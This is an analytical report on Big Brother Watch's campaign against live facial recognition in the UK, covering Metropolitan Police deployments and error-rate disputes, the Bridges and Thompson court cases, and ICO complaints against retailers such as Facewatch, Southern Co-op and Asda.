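# Big Brother Watch's influence on UK facial recognition and AI surveillance policy

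## Big Brother Watch and the growth of police facial recognition

Big Brother Watch is a British civil liberties group that campaigns against state surveillance and takes its name from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Matthew Elliott founded it in 2009, and Silkie Carlo has been its director since January 2018. It is a private limited company owned by Mark Littlewood and Lord Strasburger, and it asks the public for donations. Since 2018 it has campaigned to stop live facial recognition (LFR), in which cameras scan the faces of passers-by and immediately compare them with a watchlist of faces chosen by police. Over the same period, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, went from a handful of trials to more than four deployments a week. A deployment is one occasion when police use LFR at a given place.

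Much of the group's evidence comes from freedom of information requests to public bodies. Its staff also observe deployments. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, they stood near the cameras for five to ten minutes with observers from the rights groups Liberty and StopWatch, and saw the system match two women with men on the watchlist. The group also runs petitions. It brought a legal challenge against the Met and the Home Secretary in July 2018, and later supported another, which the Met won in 2026. It does much of this work with other groups. Thirteen organisations signed a letter asking the Met to call off the 2017 Carnival deployment, which went ahead. Big Brother Watch now leads the Stop Facial Recognition Coalition, whose members include the monitoring group Statewatch.

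Big Brother Watch's central demand has hardly changed. In May 2018, the group and 14 others called on public authorities to immediately stop using facial recognition with surveillance cameras (*"Dangerous and inaccurate" police facial recognition exposed*, 2018). Five years later, it asked for an urgent ban and extended its criticism to retailers and schools (*New report says Government should "urgently stop live facial recognition"*, 2023). Big Brother Watch (2025) again called on the government to stop the technology's use.

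Big Brother Watch also has fallback demands. In June 2026 it urged the Met to halt deployment until Parliament had legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). By then the government had promised a statute, and a Big Brother Watch spokesperson told Statewatch, for *England* (2026), that it must confine LFR to "only the most exceptional circumstances". In August the group pressed ministers to adopt safeguards it had already proposed to the Home Office. These positions are compatible, but a law that permits LFR under strict conditions would satisfy the last two and defeat the first.

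### How the three forms work

A live facial recognition deployment begins with a watchlist. Metropolitan Police policy allows the list to include people wanted by the courts, people under court orders and registered sex offenders, among others. Officers compile it no more than 24 hours before the deployment and delete it afterwards. According to the Met's account of its 2024 arrests, they then position a van carrying cameras at a place agreed in advance.

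*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) describes the next steps, which take moments. Software turns each passing face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the templates of everyone on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold chosen by the police, the system alerts an officer, who looks at the match and decides whether to stop the person. The police say the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match.

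Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, in which the system matches a passer-by to the wrong person on the watchlist, but also makes the system miss more wanted people. An error rate therefore reflects the threshold police choose as well as the quality of the software.

Retrospective facial recognition is used after an event to identify an unknown person from a stored image, which may come from CCTV, a mobile phone or a member of the public. The Metropolitan Police searches such images against part of its collection of custody photographs, and a member of staff reviews any match. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs one person with a handheld device and searches for a match on the spot. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* presents this as a tool for officers who decide they need an image of a particular person. Both forms check one chosen face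 against a database. Big Brother Watch's demand for an outright stop concentrates on live facial recognition (LFR) because it checks everybody who walks by.

### "Face Off" and the dispute over accuracy

Big Brother Watch opened the campaign on 15 May 2018 with the report "Face Off", published online as *The Lawless Growth of Facial Recognition in UK policing* (2018). It drew on more than 50 freedom of information requests. The Met had told the group that its trials produced 102 false matches and two correct ones. Neither person correctly matched was a wanted criminal. One should no longer have been on the watchlist, and the other was on a list of people who frequently contact public figures. The trials had led to no arrests. South Wales Police, which had received £2.6 million from the government for the technology, reported 2,685 matches, of which 2,451 were wrong.

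These numbers support the headline claim that nearly all the Met's matches were wrong. Two other figures in the report need correcting. The group put South Wales's 15 arrests at 0.005% of matches, but 15 out of 2,685 is 0.56%. It also gave an average error rate of 95% for the two forces, which corresponds to the simple mean of their rates. Pooling all 2,789 matches gives 91.5%, because South Wales produced far more of them than the Met.

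Labour's David Lammy backed the campaign, and the shadow home secretary, Diane Abbott, was due to speak at its launch in Parliament. The Home Office (2018) covered the report in its daily media summary, which also mentioned a blog post by the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham. Hudson (2018) reported in *Flaws in recognition technology could 'change face of policing'* that forces running trials had promised "full and overt" evaluations later that year.

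Police and campaigners have since quoted error rates that differ by several orders of magnitude, largely because they divide by different things. Big Brother Watch divided false alerts by all alerts:

102 ÷ 104 = 98.1%

The Met prefers to divide false alerts by the total number of faces scanned. That rate cannot be calculated from its 2018 figures, which do not include a count of faces, and Big Brother Watch wrote that the force had refused to disclose full statistics. If a hypothetical 100,000 people had passed the cameras, the same 102 errors would have given a rate of about 0.1%, and both percentages would have been correct for the same trials.

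The share of alerts that are false is the chance that the system has the wrong person when it flags someone. An officer deciding whether to make a stop needs that figure, as does anyone judging how far to trust an alert. The share of faces that trigger a false alert is the chance that an ordinary passer-by will be wrongly flagged. It will be small in almost any deployment, because most people in a crowd resemble nobody on the watchlist, so a system can score well on it even when most of its alerts are wrong.

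For September 2024 to September 2025 the position is reversed: the Met's headline figure is the rate per face. In the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the force reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces:

10 ÷ 3,000,000 = 0.0003%

The Met's announcement doesn't give the total number of alerts, but if each of the 962 arrests followed a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, and at most about 1% of them were false. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the share of alerts that were false, the measure Big Brother Watch had chosen, fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

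The 2018 criticism was sound when the group made it, and independent researchers soon reached a similar conclusion. The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project at the University of Essex observed the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments and found eight correct matches out of 42, an error rate of 81% (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*). The Met, which had commissioned the study, attacked its findings. Repeating the 98% figure today would mislead. Statewatch, an ally of the campaign, concedes that objections based on inaccuracy are likely to become "increasingly unconvincing".

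The role of race in false alerts remains in dispute. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* noted that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the Met's 2025 report were black. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But if every face scanned had the same chance of causing a false alert, a simple one-sided test would find the imbalance significant unless black people made up roughly half or more of those scanned. The Met deploys LFR more often in wards with a below-average share of white residents, and the make-up of the watchlists could also matter. Neither side's summary establishes whether the software, the locations or the watchlists explain the pattern.

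Both error rates also leave out people whom the system identifies correctly but whom police have no reason to arrest. Garbett counted 925 people in 2025 whom officers stopped without taking further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. False alerts can explain very few of those stops, since the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts that year. Many people on a watchlist are there because they must obey court conditions, and a stop may simply confirm that they are doing so. Big Brother Watch now emphasises this point more than mistaken identity. Responding to the Met's 2025 report, it objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest and that police had scanned millions to find them.

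### From trials to routine use

Leicestershire Police was the first British force to try live facial recognition, at the Download music festival in June 2015. The Met followed at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016. By the end of its trials in 2019, it had correctly identified ten people on its watchlists and arrested eight, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*. The Met began operational use in Stratford, east London, on 11 February 2020. The system produced no matches that day, according to Big Brother Watch's *First 'operational' use of facial recognition surveillance in Stratford, London* (2020).

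Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using LFR, has tracked its deployments since then.

| Year | Met deployments | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 122 days |
| 2021 | 0 | none |
| 2022 | 6 | 61 days |
| 2023 | 23 | 16 days |
| 2024 | 180 | 2 days |
| 2025 | 231 | 1.6 days |

Police facial recognition grew most steeply in 2024, six years into Big Brother Watch's campaign. Newham council passed a motion against live facial recognition in January 2023, but the Met has since used it there 31 times.

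Arrests rose with deployments. The Met announced 540 arrests for 2024. Counts for 2025 vary from 1,010 in South East Londoner to 1,135 in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The Met's running total had passed 2,100 by the time of its court victory in 2026. The number of faces scanned reached about 3.5 million in 2025, and Statewatch reports another 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026, but only 44 London arrests in that period. The arrest figure must be too low if the Met's figures for Croydon, in south London, are correct, since the Croydon cameras alone account for more.

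Those cameras were the Met's first on fixed mountings. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it attached them to lampposts and other street furniture at two points on Croydon's high street and monitored the feeds remotely, which freed its vans to be used elsewhere. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests over 24 operations, with one false alert and more than 470,000 people passing the cameras. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and that offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

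The arrests are good evidence that the cameras help police find people, but the falls in crime are much weaker evidence that they prevent offences. The Met offered no comparison with a similar area without cameras, so a wider decline could account for some or all of the change. The street also had extra police whenever the cameras were on, which was for about 100 hours in six months, as implied by an arrest every 35 minutes. Removing 173 suspects may have reduced crime, but the published figures are not enough to separate that effect from the others. Statewatch asked for the full evaluation and learned that the findings would appear in an annual report around October 2026.

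British Transport Police began a trial of live facial recognition at Victoria Underground station in February 2026 and planned to rotate it among stations until November. Jaffer (2026) reported in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that no alert had led to a confirmed match by August. The force said it had deliberately set a high threshold to avoid misidentification. Crime fell during the operations, which the force attributed to broader policing and the presence of more officers.

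The technology has spread quickly elsewhere. "Face Off" identified three forces that had deployed it by 2018. Statewatch's 2026 list names 14 in England and Wales, but omits Leicestershire and British Transport Police. The government first funded ten LFR vans for seven forces, then announced 40 more in January 2026. That would bring the total to 50, enough for every force in England and Wales to have one.

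In May 2026 the Met used LFR to police a protest for the first time, at the "Unite the Kingdom" march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. "Face Off" had recorded South Wales Police scanning a demonstration outside an arms fair in March 2018, although Statewatch calls the Met's deployment the first at a protest anywhere. The Met is also running a six-month trial of handheld facial recognition, limited to what it calls a small number of trained users in frontline and custody roles. It set a 2025/26 budget of £763,000 for the handheld technology while still saying on its website that it did not use it.

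In June the Met announced that fixed cameras would also spread to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, argued that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals through technology", as quoted in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Permanent cameras on Oxford Street were to follow in December, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), but there is no confirmation yet that they are running.

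Public opinion does not clearly favour either side. Jaffer reported an Opinium poll in which 70% of Londoners supported some police use of facial recognition, while 72% wanted the public to have a say in how it is used. The poll was commissioned by a facial verification company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the results suggest that more people would support the group's fallback demands than its call for a ban.

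### Judging the group's influence

Police have plainly not stopped using LFR. Whether the campaign changed the terms on which they use it is harder to establish, because so many others wanted changes too. Four questions help with each case:

- Did the outcome match what Big Brother Watch had asked for?
- Did it come after the group's campaign on the point?
- What reason did the decision-maker give?
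- Who else was pressing for the same thing?

In March 2018 Baroness Williams, a Home Office minister, told a Commons committee that the government would create a facial recognition board including the police, the Information Commissioner and the commissioners for biometrics and surveillance cameras. Her stated aim was to "improve independent oversight and governance". In "Face Off", Big Brother Watch attributed the decision to "pressure from NGOs and parliamentarians". The timing partly supports the group's claim to influence, since it had organised against the Carnival deployment the previous summer, although its national campaign had yet to begin. The outcome supports that claim less, because the group wanted police to stop using the cameras and criticised the idea of a board guiding the use of a power that it believed they did not have. Others were also applying pressure, including the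 London Assembly's oversight committee, which had asked the mayor in February to consider suspending the technology until a clear legal framework existed. At most, the evidence shows that Big Brother Watch contributed to the collective pressure that led to the board, which fell well short of what the group had demanded.

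## The Metropolitan Police's revised rules and the failed court challenge

### The first claim and the Bridges ruling

Big Brother Watch first took the Met to court in July 2018, two months after publishing "Face Off". It brought the claim with Jenny Jones, a Green member of the House of Lords. The claim set no precedent. When the High Court ruled on the Met's cameras in 2026, the earlier live facial recognition rulings it had to consider came from another case, *Bridges*.

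Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police with the backing of Liberty, not Big Brother Watch. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The appeal judges held that the force's rules left individual officers too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. The rules let officers list "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges found too subjective, and gave no criteria for choosing locations. The judges also found that the force had not done enough to check its software for racial and sex bias, as equality law required.

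The *Bridges* ruling restricted LFR less than campaigners might have hoped, because it required forces to write clearer rules but still allowed those rules to be permissive. Bridges's lawyers had argued that police should put only serious criminals on watchlists, use LFR only at places such as airports and large events, and have grounds to expect wanted people at the location. Holgate and Farbey (2026) later noted in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that neither court had considered these limits necessary. The Court of Appeal also thought that the effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist was negligible, and that the number of people affected did not give it more weight.

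The two groups' efforts overlapped. Silkie Carlo led Liberty's policy work on surveillance before joining Big Brother Watch, and two of Bridges's barristers, Dan Squires and Aidan Wills, later represented her against the Met.

### Shaun Thompson and the second claim

On 23 February 2024, police cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with the youth group Street Fathers, to an image of his brother, and officers stopped Thompson. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

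The officers doubted that Thompson was the right man, but they questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He showed them a photograph of his passport, and they ended the stop after checking police records on his brother. Big Brother Watch's *Met police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition* puts the stop at almost 30 minutes, while the group's later account puts it at more than 20. Carlo was monitoring the deployment and saw the stop.

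Thompson and Carlo applied for judicial review on 24 May 2024. Thompson argued that the Met's rules breached his right to privacy because they put too few limits on watchlists and locations. Carlo argued that the rules infringed her freedom of expression and assembly. She had stayed away from a republican demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced that it would use LFR there.

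On 4 June the Met asked the claimants to pause the case while it carried out a "thorough and detailed" review of its policy. It accepted that some passages were unclear and might make its approach look more permissive than it intended. The claimants refused, but a judge granted the pause, and the Met published a new policy on 11 September. The claimants then amended their case to challenge the new rules. In December the parties agreed to withdraw the original grounds. The terms included an undisclosed payment to Thompson, which is the clearest result of the litigation.

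### The policy of September 2024

The new policy allows LFR in three situations, each with its own rules on locations and watchlists. Holgate and Farbey set them out in detail.

| Permitted use | Where cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots for crime or missing people | The hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | For crime: people suspected of serious crime or of offences typical of the hotspot, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain court orders or public protection arrangements. For missing people: everyone the Met is seeking as missing |
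| Protective security operations | In or near critical infrastructure, or a public event that faces a likely threat | People with terrorism convictions, people suspected of serious crime or of offences that threaten public safety, people wanted by the courts, and people under certain orders |
| Specific intelligence | A place where intelligence suggests that a particular person is likely to be | People suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, offenders under public protection arrangements, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime |

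Most of the later dispute concerned crime hotspots, which are areas 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the speed at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. To find them, the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons with 200-metre sides, each covering about ten hectares. It scores each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred, then adjusts the score for conditions in neighbouring hexagons. Even the safest command area has hotspots, because the Met compares places only with others in the same command area.

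An officer who wants to use LFR must apply in writing. For a crime hotspot, the authorising officer must approve the main types of offence that the deployment will target. The authorising officer must also decide whether any deployment is proportionate, in three steps:

1. Is it likely to achieve a permitted policing aim?
2. Could a less intrusive method achieve the same aim?
3. Does it strike a fair balance between that aim and the rights of the people it affects?

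If the deployment fails this test, the officer must refuse permission. A commander at the scene can also stop the deployment at any time. Under the policy, an alert alone does not give officers sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain anyone.

### Did the claim prompt the new policy?

The Met decided to hold a review on 14 March 2024, ten weeks before the claim, and Holgate and Farbey noted that date in a footnote. The review's stated purpose was to see whether operational experience called for changes. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* credits the case with having "already driven meaningful change", and says the Met committed to a review after the legal action began.

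The claim therefore did not start the review. Thompson's stop might have contributed, since it came 20 days before the decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Claimants normally send a warning letter before seeking judicial review. A letter that reached the Met by 14 March would strengthen the group's case, but the judges' chronology does not mention one.

The claim is more likely to have influenced what the new policy contained. The Met had more than three months to consider the claimants' arguments before it published the policy, and Big Brother Watch writes that the force promised to take them into account. The new rules also cover watchlists and locations, the two subjects of the complaint, but the Court of Appeal had already told police in 2020 to address both. *Just saying…*, by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, instead places the change after the National Physical Laboratory's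 2023 evaluation of the Met's software. The evidence suggests that the claim contributed to the wording, but does not show which passages it changed.

The judgment also cannot be used to determine how much the rules changed, because neither side showed the judges the earlier policy. According to Big Brother Watch, the Met removed broad watchlist categories for "victims", people at "risk of harm" and the "associates" of others on the list. Narrower versions of the first two remain. Police can still list a victim of serious crime, or a vulnerable person who needs help to stay safe, if they have specific intelligence that the person is likely to be in the area.

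Watchlists did not become noticeably shorter under the Met's more detailed rules either. In 2023 and 2024 they held between about 10,000 and 17,000 names. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the equality regulator, examined the 130 deployments in the first eight months of the new policy and found watchlists of 13,419 to 19,199 names, with an average of 15,537. On average, police positively identified 0.06% of the people on the list, or about nine per deployment.

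### Why the High Court rejected the challenge

Lord Justice Holgate and Mrs Justice Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. The only question was whether the policy left officers too much discretion to count as "law" under the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention permits interference with privacy, expression or assembly only under rules that are public and whose effects are reasonably foreseeable. A broad discretion can meet that standard, but not if decisions depend in practice on the will of the officer making them.

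The claimants accepted that the Met had the power to use LFR and that doing so was not always unlawful. Big Brother Watch had gone much further in "Face Off", where it argued that police had no such power. Even if the claimants had won completely, the Met would have had to rewrite its policy, not abandon the technology.

The claimants focused on crime hotspots, arguing that the definition let police choose almost any busy place in London. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, estimated for them that hotspots could cover 47% of the Met's area and their access routes another 38%, for a total of 85%. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on facial recognition for the Met and nationally, replied that he had counted private property and the Thames. The Met estimated that hotspots covered 25% of London, and that the parts of them where it could deploy cameras covered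 7.6%. Utley then measured only roads and paths and arrived at 62%.

These estimates conflict less than they appear to, because the Met divided the usable space in hotspots by the whole area of London, while Utley's revised figure was a share of roads and paths alone. The same hotspots can be a small share of London's land and a large share of the places where people walk. The definition of a hotspot may also explain part of the difference in the hotspot estimates. An area qualifies if it is in the top quarter for either its crime rate or the rise in that rate, so hotspots would cover almost half of London if those two groups barely overlapped.

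Holgate and Farbey declined to choose between the figures. They reasoned that a rule's lawfulness depended on whether it was clear or arbitrary, not on the size of the area it covered. They refused to admit Utley's reports and noted that he had measured area, while the claimants' complaint was about busy places. Chiswick's evidence on that point impressed them. About 97 faces a minute had passed the cameras during a deployment in Shepherd's Bush, compared with fewer than nine a minute during one in Thornton Heath. Both places were crime hotspots, while busy sites such as Tate Modern and Tower Bridge were not.

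The judges gave three main reasons for upholding the policy. Its rules on the purpose, watchlist and location of a deployment worked together, so an officer could not simply pick a crowded street. Police could add some people to a hotspot watchlist only if their suspected offences matched the types of crime found at that hotspot. And every deployment had to pass the proportionality test. The claimants objected that police could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot, but the judges read the phrase as meaning the Met's collective knowledge of London, not one officer's hunch.

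The second reason has a significant gap. The Met's barrister accepted that suspected serious criminals, people wanted by the courts and offenders under public protection arrangements need not have any connection to the location. The judges answered that adding such names did not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by, because the cameras would scan them anyway. That is true if police would have deployed the cameras regardless, but a longer list of names can also make a deployment seem more worthwhile. The judges did not decide whether this was an effective style of policing.

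The judges gave much of Carlo's evidence no weight. They accepted that she knew a great deal about how LFR worked in London, but said she had not taken on an expert witness's duty to be objective and "plainly adopts the role of an advocate". They therefore treated most of her first statement as inadmissible opinion. They excluded her third and fifth statements entirely. The fifth included an account of officers stopping people who had covered their faces, which concerned police conduct and not the terms of the policy. The judges also criticised the Met, excluding Chiswick's third statement and likening her exchanges with Utley to a game of ping-pong.

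### Was the claim too narrow?

William Page, of Birmingham Law School, called the claimants' arguments "surprisingly narrow" in an article for the law blog Inforrm. The claimants did not ask the judges to decide whether the Met's use of LFR was proportionate, or whether the force had met its legal duty to consider equality. Their barrister raised the risk of racial discrimination, but the judges found it "no more than faintly asserted".

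Page's criticism is most persuasive on equality. Bridges had won on that ground, and the Met's tendency to deploy in less white parts of London gave the claimants some basis for an equality argument, though success was far from certain. The Met had an equality assessment, and Chiswick told the court that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. The claimants did not challenge that finding. Oswald and colleagues think they should have, because the laboratory worked under test conditions and found racial bias at lower match thresholds. Even an unbiased system could raise equality concerns if police repeatedly used it in the same communities.

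A challenge based on proportionality would have been harder to win. The Court of Appeal had already rejected one in *Bridges*, and the High Court would have had to follow that reasoning or find a relevant difference. Thompson had suffered much more than a passing scan, but he was stopped under the old policy and had settled that part of his case.

Page also regrets that the ruling left fixed cameras and reused watchlists unresolved. The narrowness of the claimants' case explains only the watchlist omission. The claimants did ask the judges to consider permanent systems like the one in Croydon, but the judges refused to speculate about where they might lead. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain why watchlists used in different places were exactly the same size, but they could not go further because the claimants had challenged the wording of the policy and not how police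 applied it.

The claimants' choice to focus on excessive discretion was understandable, since that argument had succeeded in *Bridges*. But by 2024 the Met had written the kind of criteria that South Wales Police had lacked. The judges found it "telling" that Squires could not name a specific missing safeguard. A wider claim might also have failed, but it would have tested more of Big Brother Watch's objections.

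### Police leaders, campaigners and the appeal

Sir Mark Rowley called the ruling a "significant and important victory for public safety". In remarks quoted in The Register's *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*, he said that the public supported LFR and that it worked. He argued that the question was now "why we would choose not to" use it, and urged ministers and Parliament to enable such technology "rather than over-regulate" it.

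Rowley was right that the judges had found the Met's policy lawful, but they did not decide whether LFR works or whether police should use it, and stressed that such choices were not theirs to make. His claim about public support is also incomplete. The poll Jaffer reported found majority support for some police use, but most Londoners also had concerns, including errors, racial bias and privacy.

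The policing minister, Sarah Jones, was blunter about the campaigners, saying in remarks reported by The Canary that the technology put dangerous rapists and murderers behind bars and "I question any group who call that ...". She added that law-abiding people had nothing to fear, but Thompson's experience is a direct counterexample. In Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, he said that his bank cards and passport had not convinced officers of the mistake. Carlo called the judgment disappointing and argued that police should reserve LFR for the most serious cases.

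Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, has been more conciliatory, saying that LFR had a difficult start and that consultation was necessary. Oswald and colleagues wanted both sides to stop talking of fights and victories because they thought this language discouraged a proper evaluation. They called for an independent regulator with powers to intervene in how police use the technology.

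The Met announced its fixed cameras for the West End in June without waiting for a law, although the judges had declined to consider the consequences of permanent systems. Liberty's director, Akiko Hart, said the force should pause its use of live facial recognition until a law was in place (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). Big Brother Watch made the same demand that month, so it would be difficult to credit any future pause to either group alone.

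Campaigners have also pressed forces outside London. In August 2026, a joint letter urged Nottinghamshire Police to stop using LFR. Essex Police reportedly paused its LFR cameras in 2026 over racial bias. If confirmed, that pause would come closer to Big Brother Watch's demand than anything the Met has conceded. But it would count as the campaign's achievement only if it resulted from outside pressure rather than the force's own testing or a regulator's intervention.

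Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money to support him. It is not confirmed that the Court of Appeal has agreed to hear the case. Unless it overturns the ruling, the Met can continue to use LFR under the 2024 policy.

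## Shops, the data protection regulator and government data searches

The human rights arguments that Thompson and Carlo used against the Met apply to public bodies. Shops that scan customers' faces are mainly subject to data protection law, so Big Brother Watch took its case against retailers to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces it. Private operators had not faced the kind of legal scrutiny that police faced in *Bridges*, according to *Public or Private Eye?* (2025), a barristers' bulletin from 5 Essex Chambers.

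### How Facewatch's shared watchlist works

Facewatch is a British company that supplies LFR to shops, including branches of Sainsbury's, B&M and Spar. Its cameras alert staff when someone on the watchlist comes in. Shop staff, not police, build that list by reporting incidents and confirming that their reports are accurate. The person reported becomes a "subject of interest".

Other shops that subscribe to Facewatch also receive alerts about a listed person. In 2022 Facewatch could share an image with shops up to 8 miles away in London and up to 46 miles away in rural areas, according to Big Brother Watch (2022). Southern Co-op, a regional supermarket chain, kept people on its list for up to two years without telling them. People could be listed without a conviction or even a police report.

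Byron Long's case shows how this can go wrong. In April 2025 an employee at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Long in front of other customers that he was a thief and had to leave. The shop had accused him of stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. Shipton (2026) reported in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* that CCTV footage showed him paying for £7 of cat treats. B&M apologised and offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused. Facewatch suspended the user who had submitted the report.

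The system seems to have recognised the right man, but the accusation linked to his face was wrong, so more accurate software would not have helped him. The ICO was seeking information from both companies by February 2026, but no action against them has been confirmed.

### The Southern Co-op complaint

Southern Co-op began using Facewatch in late 2020, in shops with higher crime. It had cameras in 18 shops that December, according to Biometric Update's *Sampson talks ethics with Facewatch as biometric privacy concerns resurface*, and in 35 by July 2022. That month Big Brother Watch asked the ICO to stop the chain using the system, in what it called the first known legal complaint about facial recognition in British retail.

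The complaint, sent through the data rights firm AWO, made four main allegations:

- The system created a biometric profile of every visitor without a strong enough justification.
- Staff could put people on a secret watchlist with no fair process.
- The software carried a risk of bias and mistaken identity.
- Facewatch could keep photographs of shoppers who were not on any watchlist for days, to "improve its system".

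Facewatch said the last allegation was untrue and that it did not collect shoppers' images for that purpose. Big Brother Watch said the claim came from Facewatch's own documents. The published parts of the ICO's findings do not show which account is correct.

The ICO closed its investigation in March 2023. In its letter to Facewatch, the ICO (2023) accepted that preventing crime was a legitimate reason to process people's data, and that the law allowed companies to use biometric data for it. But it had found Facewatch failed to balance that interest against individuals' rights. The breaches involved fairness, transparency, why Facewatch used data, how long it kept them, and its legal basis for processing them. They also involved the stricter rules on biometric data and data about alleged crimes, as well as children's rights.

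Even so, the ICO decided that regulatory action was "not required", because Facewatch had made or promised improvements. Bonner (2023), the deputy commissioner responsible for the case, described three of them. Facewatch would focus on repeat offenders and people who committed significant offences, appoint a data protection officer, and keep people it classed as vulnerable off the watchlist. The ICO blacked out the list of improvements in the published letter, so outsiders cannot check whether Facewatch carried them all out. Long's case raises doubts about the promised focus on repeat and significant offending, because the only incident B&M cited against him was an alleged theft of £75, which is hard to call either.

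### How much did the complaint achieve?

The findings support much of what Big Brother Watch alleged in its complaint about Southern Co-op. Big Brother Watch (2023) said that they vindicated the complaint, and wrote that the ICO had announced an investigation after receiving it. But the complaint cannot have prompted the investigation, because the ICO had sent Facewatch its assessment, including the breaches, on 9 February 2022, more than five months earlier. The complaint might have influenced the later stages, since the ICO asked Facewatch for more information in September 2022, but the closing letter does not mention it.

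Big Brother Watch did not get the result it wanted either. In *ICO investigation into Facewatch* (2023), Southern Co-op praised Facewatch for improving its product and defended the cameras as a way to protect staff from violence and abuse. The chain said a small number of its shops each used a single camera at the entrance. Big Brother Watch contrasted the ICO's leniency with Spain's regulator, which had fined a supermarket chain about €2.5 million for using live facial recognition.

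The group was more successful at exposing what had happened. Bonner's public statement referred only to "areas of concern", but Big Brother Watch obtained the letter listing the breaches through a freedom of information request. Facewatch had been advertising that the ICO had found it "fully compliant" with data protection law. The ICO told the company on 16 May 2023 that this was misleading, and by the next day Facewatch had apologised and removed the claim. The correspondence does not identify who alerted the regulator.

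Through another information request, the group obtained minutes of a March 2023 meeting between Facewatch and Chris Philp, then the policing minister, after which officials were to draft a letter to the ICO about the effects of retail crime, as The Independent reported. National Technology News' *Home Office threatened regulator over response to private facial recognition firm* describes emails in which an official told the ICO that Philp would write to the commissioner, and offered to prevent this if the regulator was about to act "in Facewatch's favour". The ICO closed its Facewatch case that same month, giving the company's improvements as its reason. The emails are evidence of pressure on an independent regulator, but they do not show that the pressure worked.

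### Why retailers kept buying the technology

Sainsbury's says its system flags only people with a record of theft or aggression and instantly deletes everyone else's data, as Courthouse News reported. It also says that 90% of the people it identifies do not come back. SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) repeats this figure. That would matter to staff who repeatedly deal with the same offenders. But the claim comes with no estimate of how many would have stayed away anyway, and some may have gone to shops without cameras.

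Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, told Courthouse News that facial recognition had become cheap and easy to use just as shoplifting was rising. Those incentives help explain why bad publicity has had so little effect. Asian Trader (2026) reported that Facewatch issued 252,943 alerts in 2024 and 516,739 in 2025, and that the daily rate rose again in the first half of 2026. The increase could reflect more cameras, longer watchlists or more offending, so it is better evidence of the system's growth than of its success.

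Big Brother Watch urged shoppers to boycott Sainsbury's. The chain had Facewatch in 55 shops by July 2026 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026). In November Tesco chose retrospective facial recognition for about 3,000 shops. Big Brother Watch also condemned this as mass surveillance in *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Tesco's choice means shoppers don't face a live check at the door, but there is no evidence that the group's campaign influenced it.

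### The Asda trial

In March 2025, Asda announced a trial of LFR at five Greater Manchester shops, using a different supplier, FaiceTech. It planned to run the trial for two months before deciding whether to extend it. Liz Evans, an Asda executive, said the rise in shoplifting and violence against staff was unacceptable and that the company had to consider every option for reducing both.

Big Brother Watch's supporters sent Asda about 5,425 emails within weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Asda hit with thousands of complaints over facial recognition tech* (2025). On 21 May the group asked the ICO to halt Asda's facial recognition trial. In *Asda faces legal complaint after “unlawful” facial recognition trial* (2025), Big Brother Watch argued that Asda was taking serious risks with shoppers' data for private benefit, and that a national rollout would affect tens of millions of people. It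 also objected that Asda shared allegations about people between its shops without telling the people concerned.

In April, a week after Asda's announcement, the ICO had already said that retailers had a legitimate interest in using facial recognition to prevent crime, as long as they carried out the necessary checks. Biometric Update reported the statement in *UK sees mixed messages on facial recognition in retail*. Because the regulator accepted the purpose of Asda's system, Big Brother Watch had to show in its complaint that the system was disproportionate or badly run.

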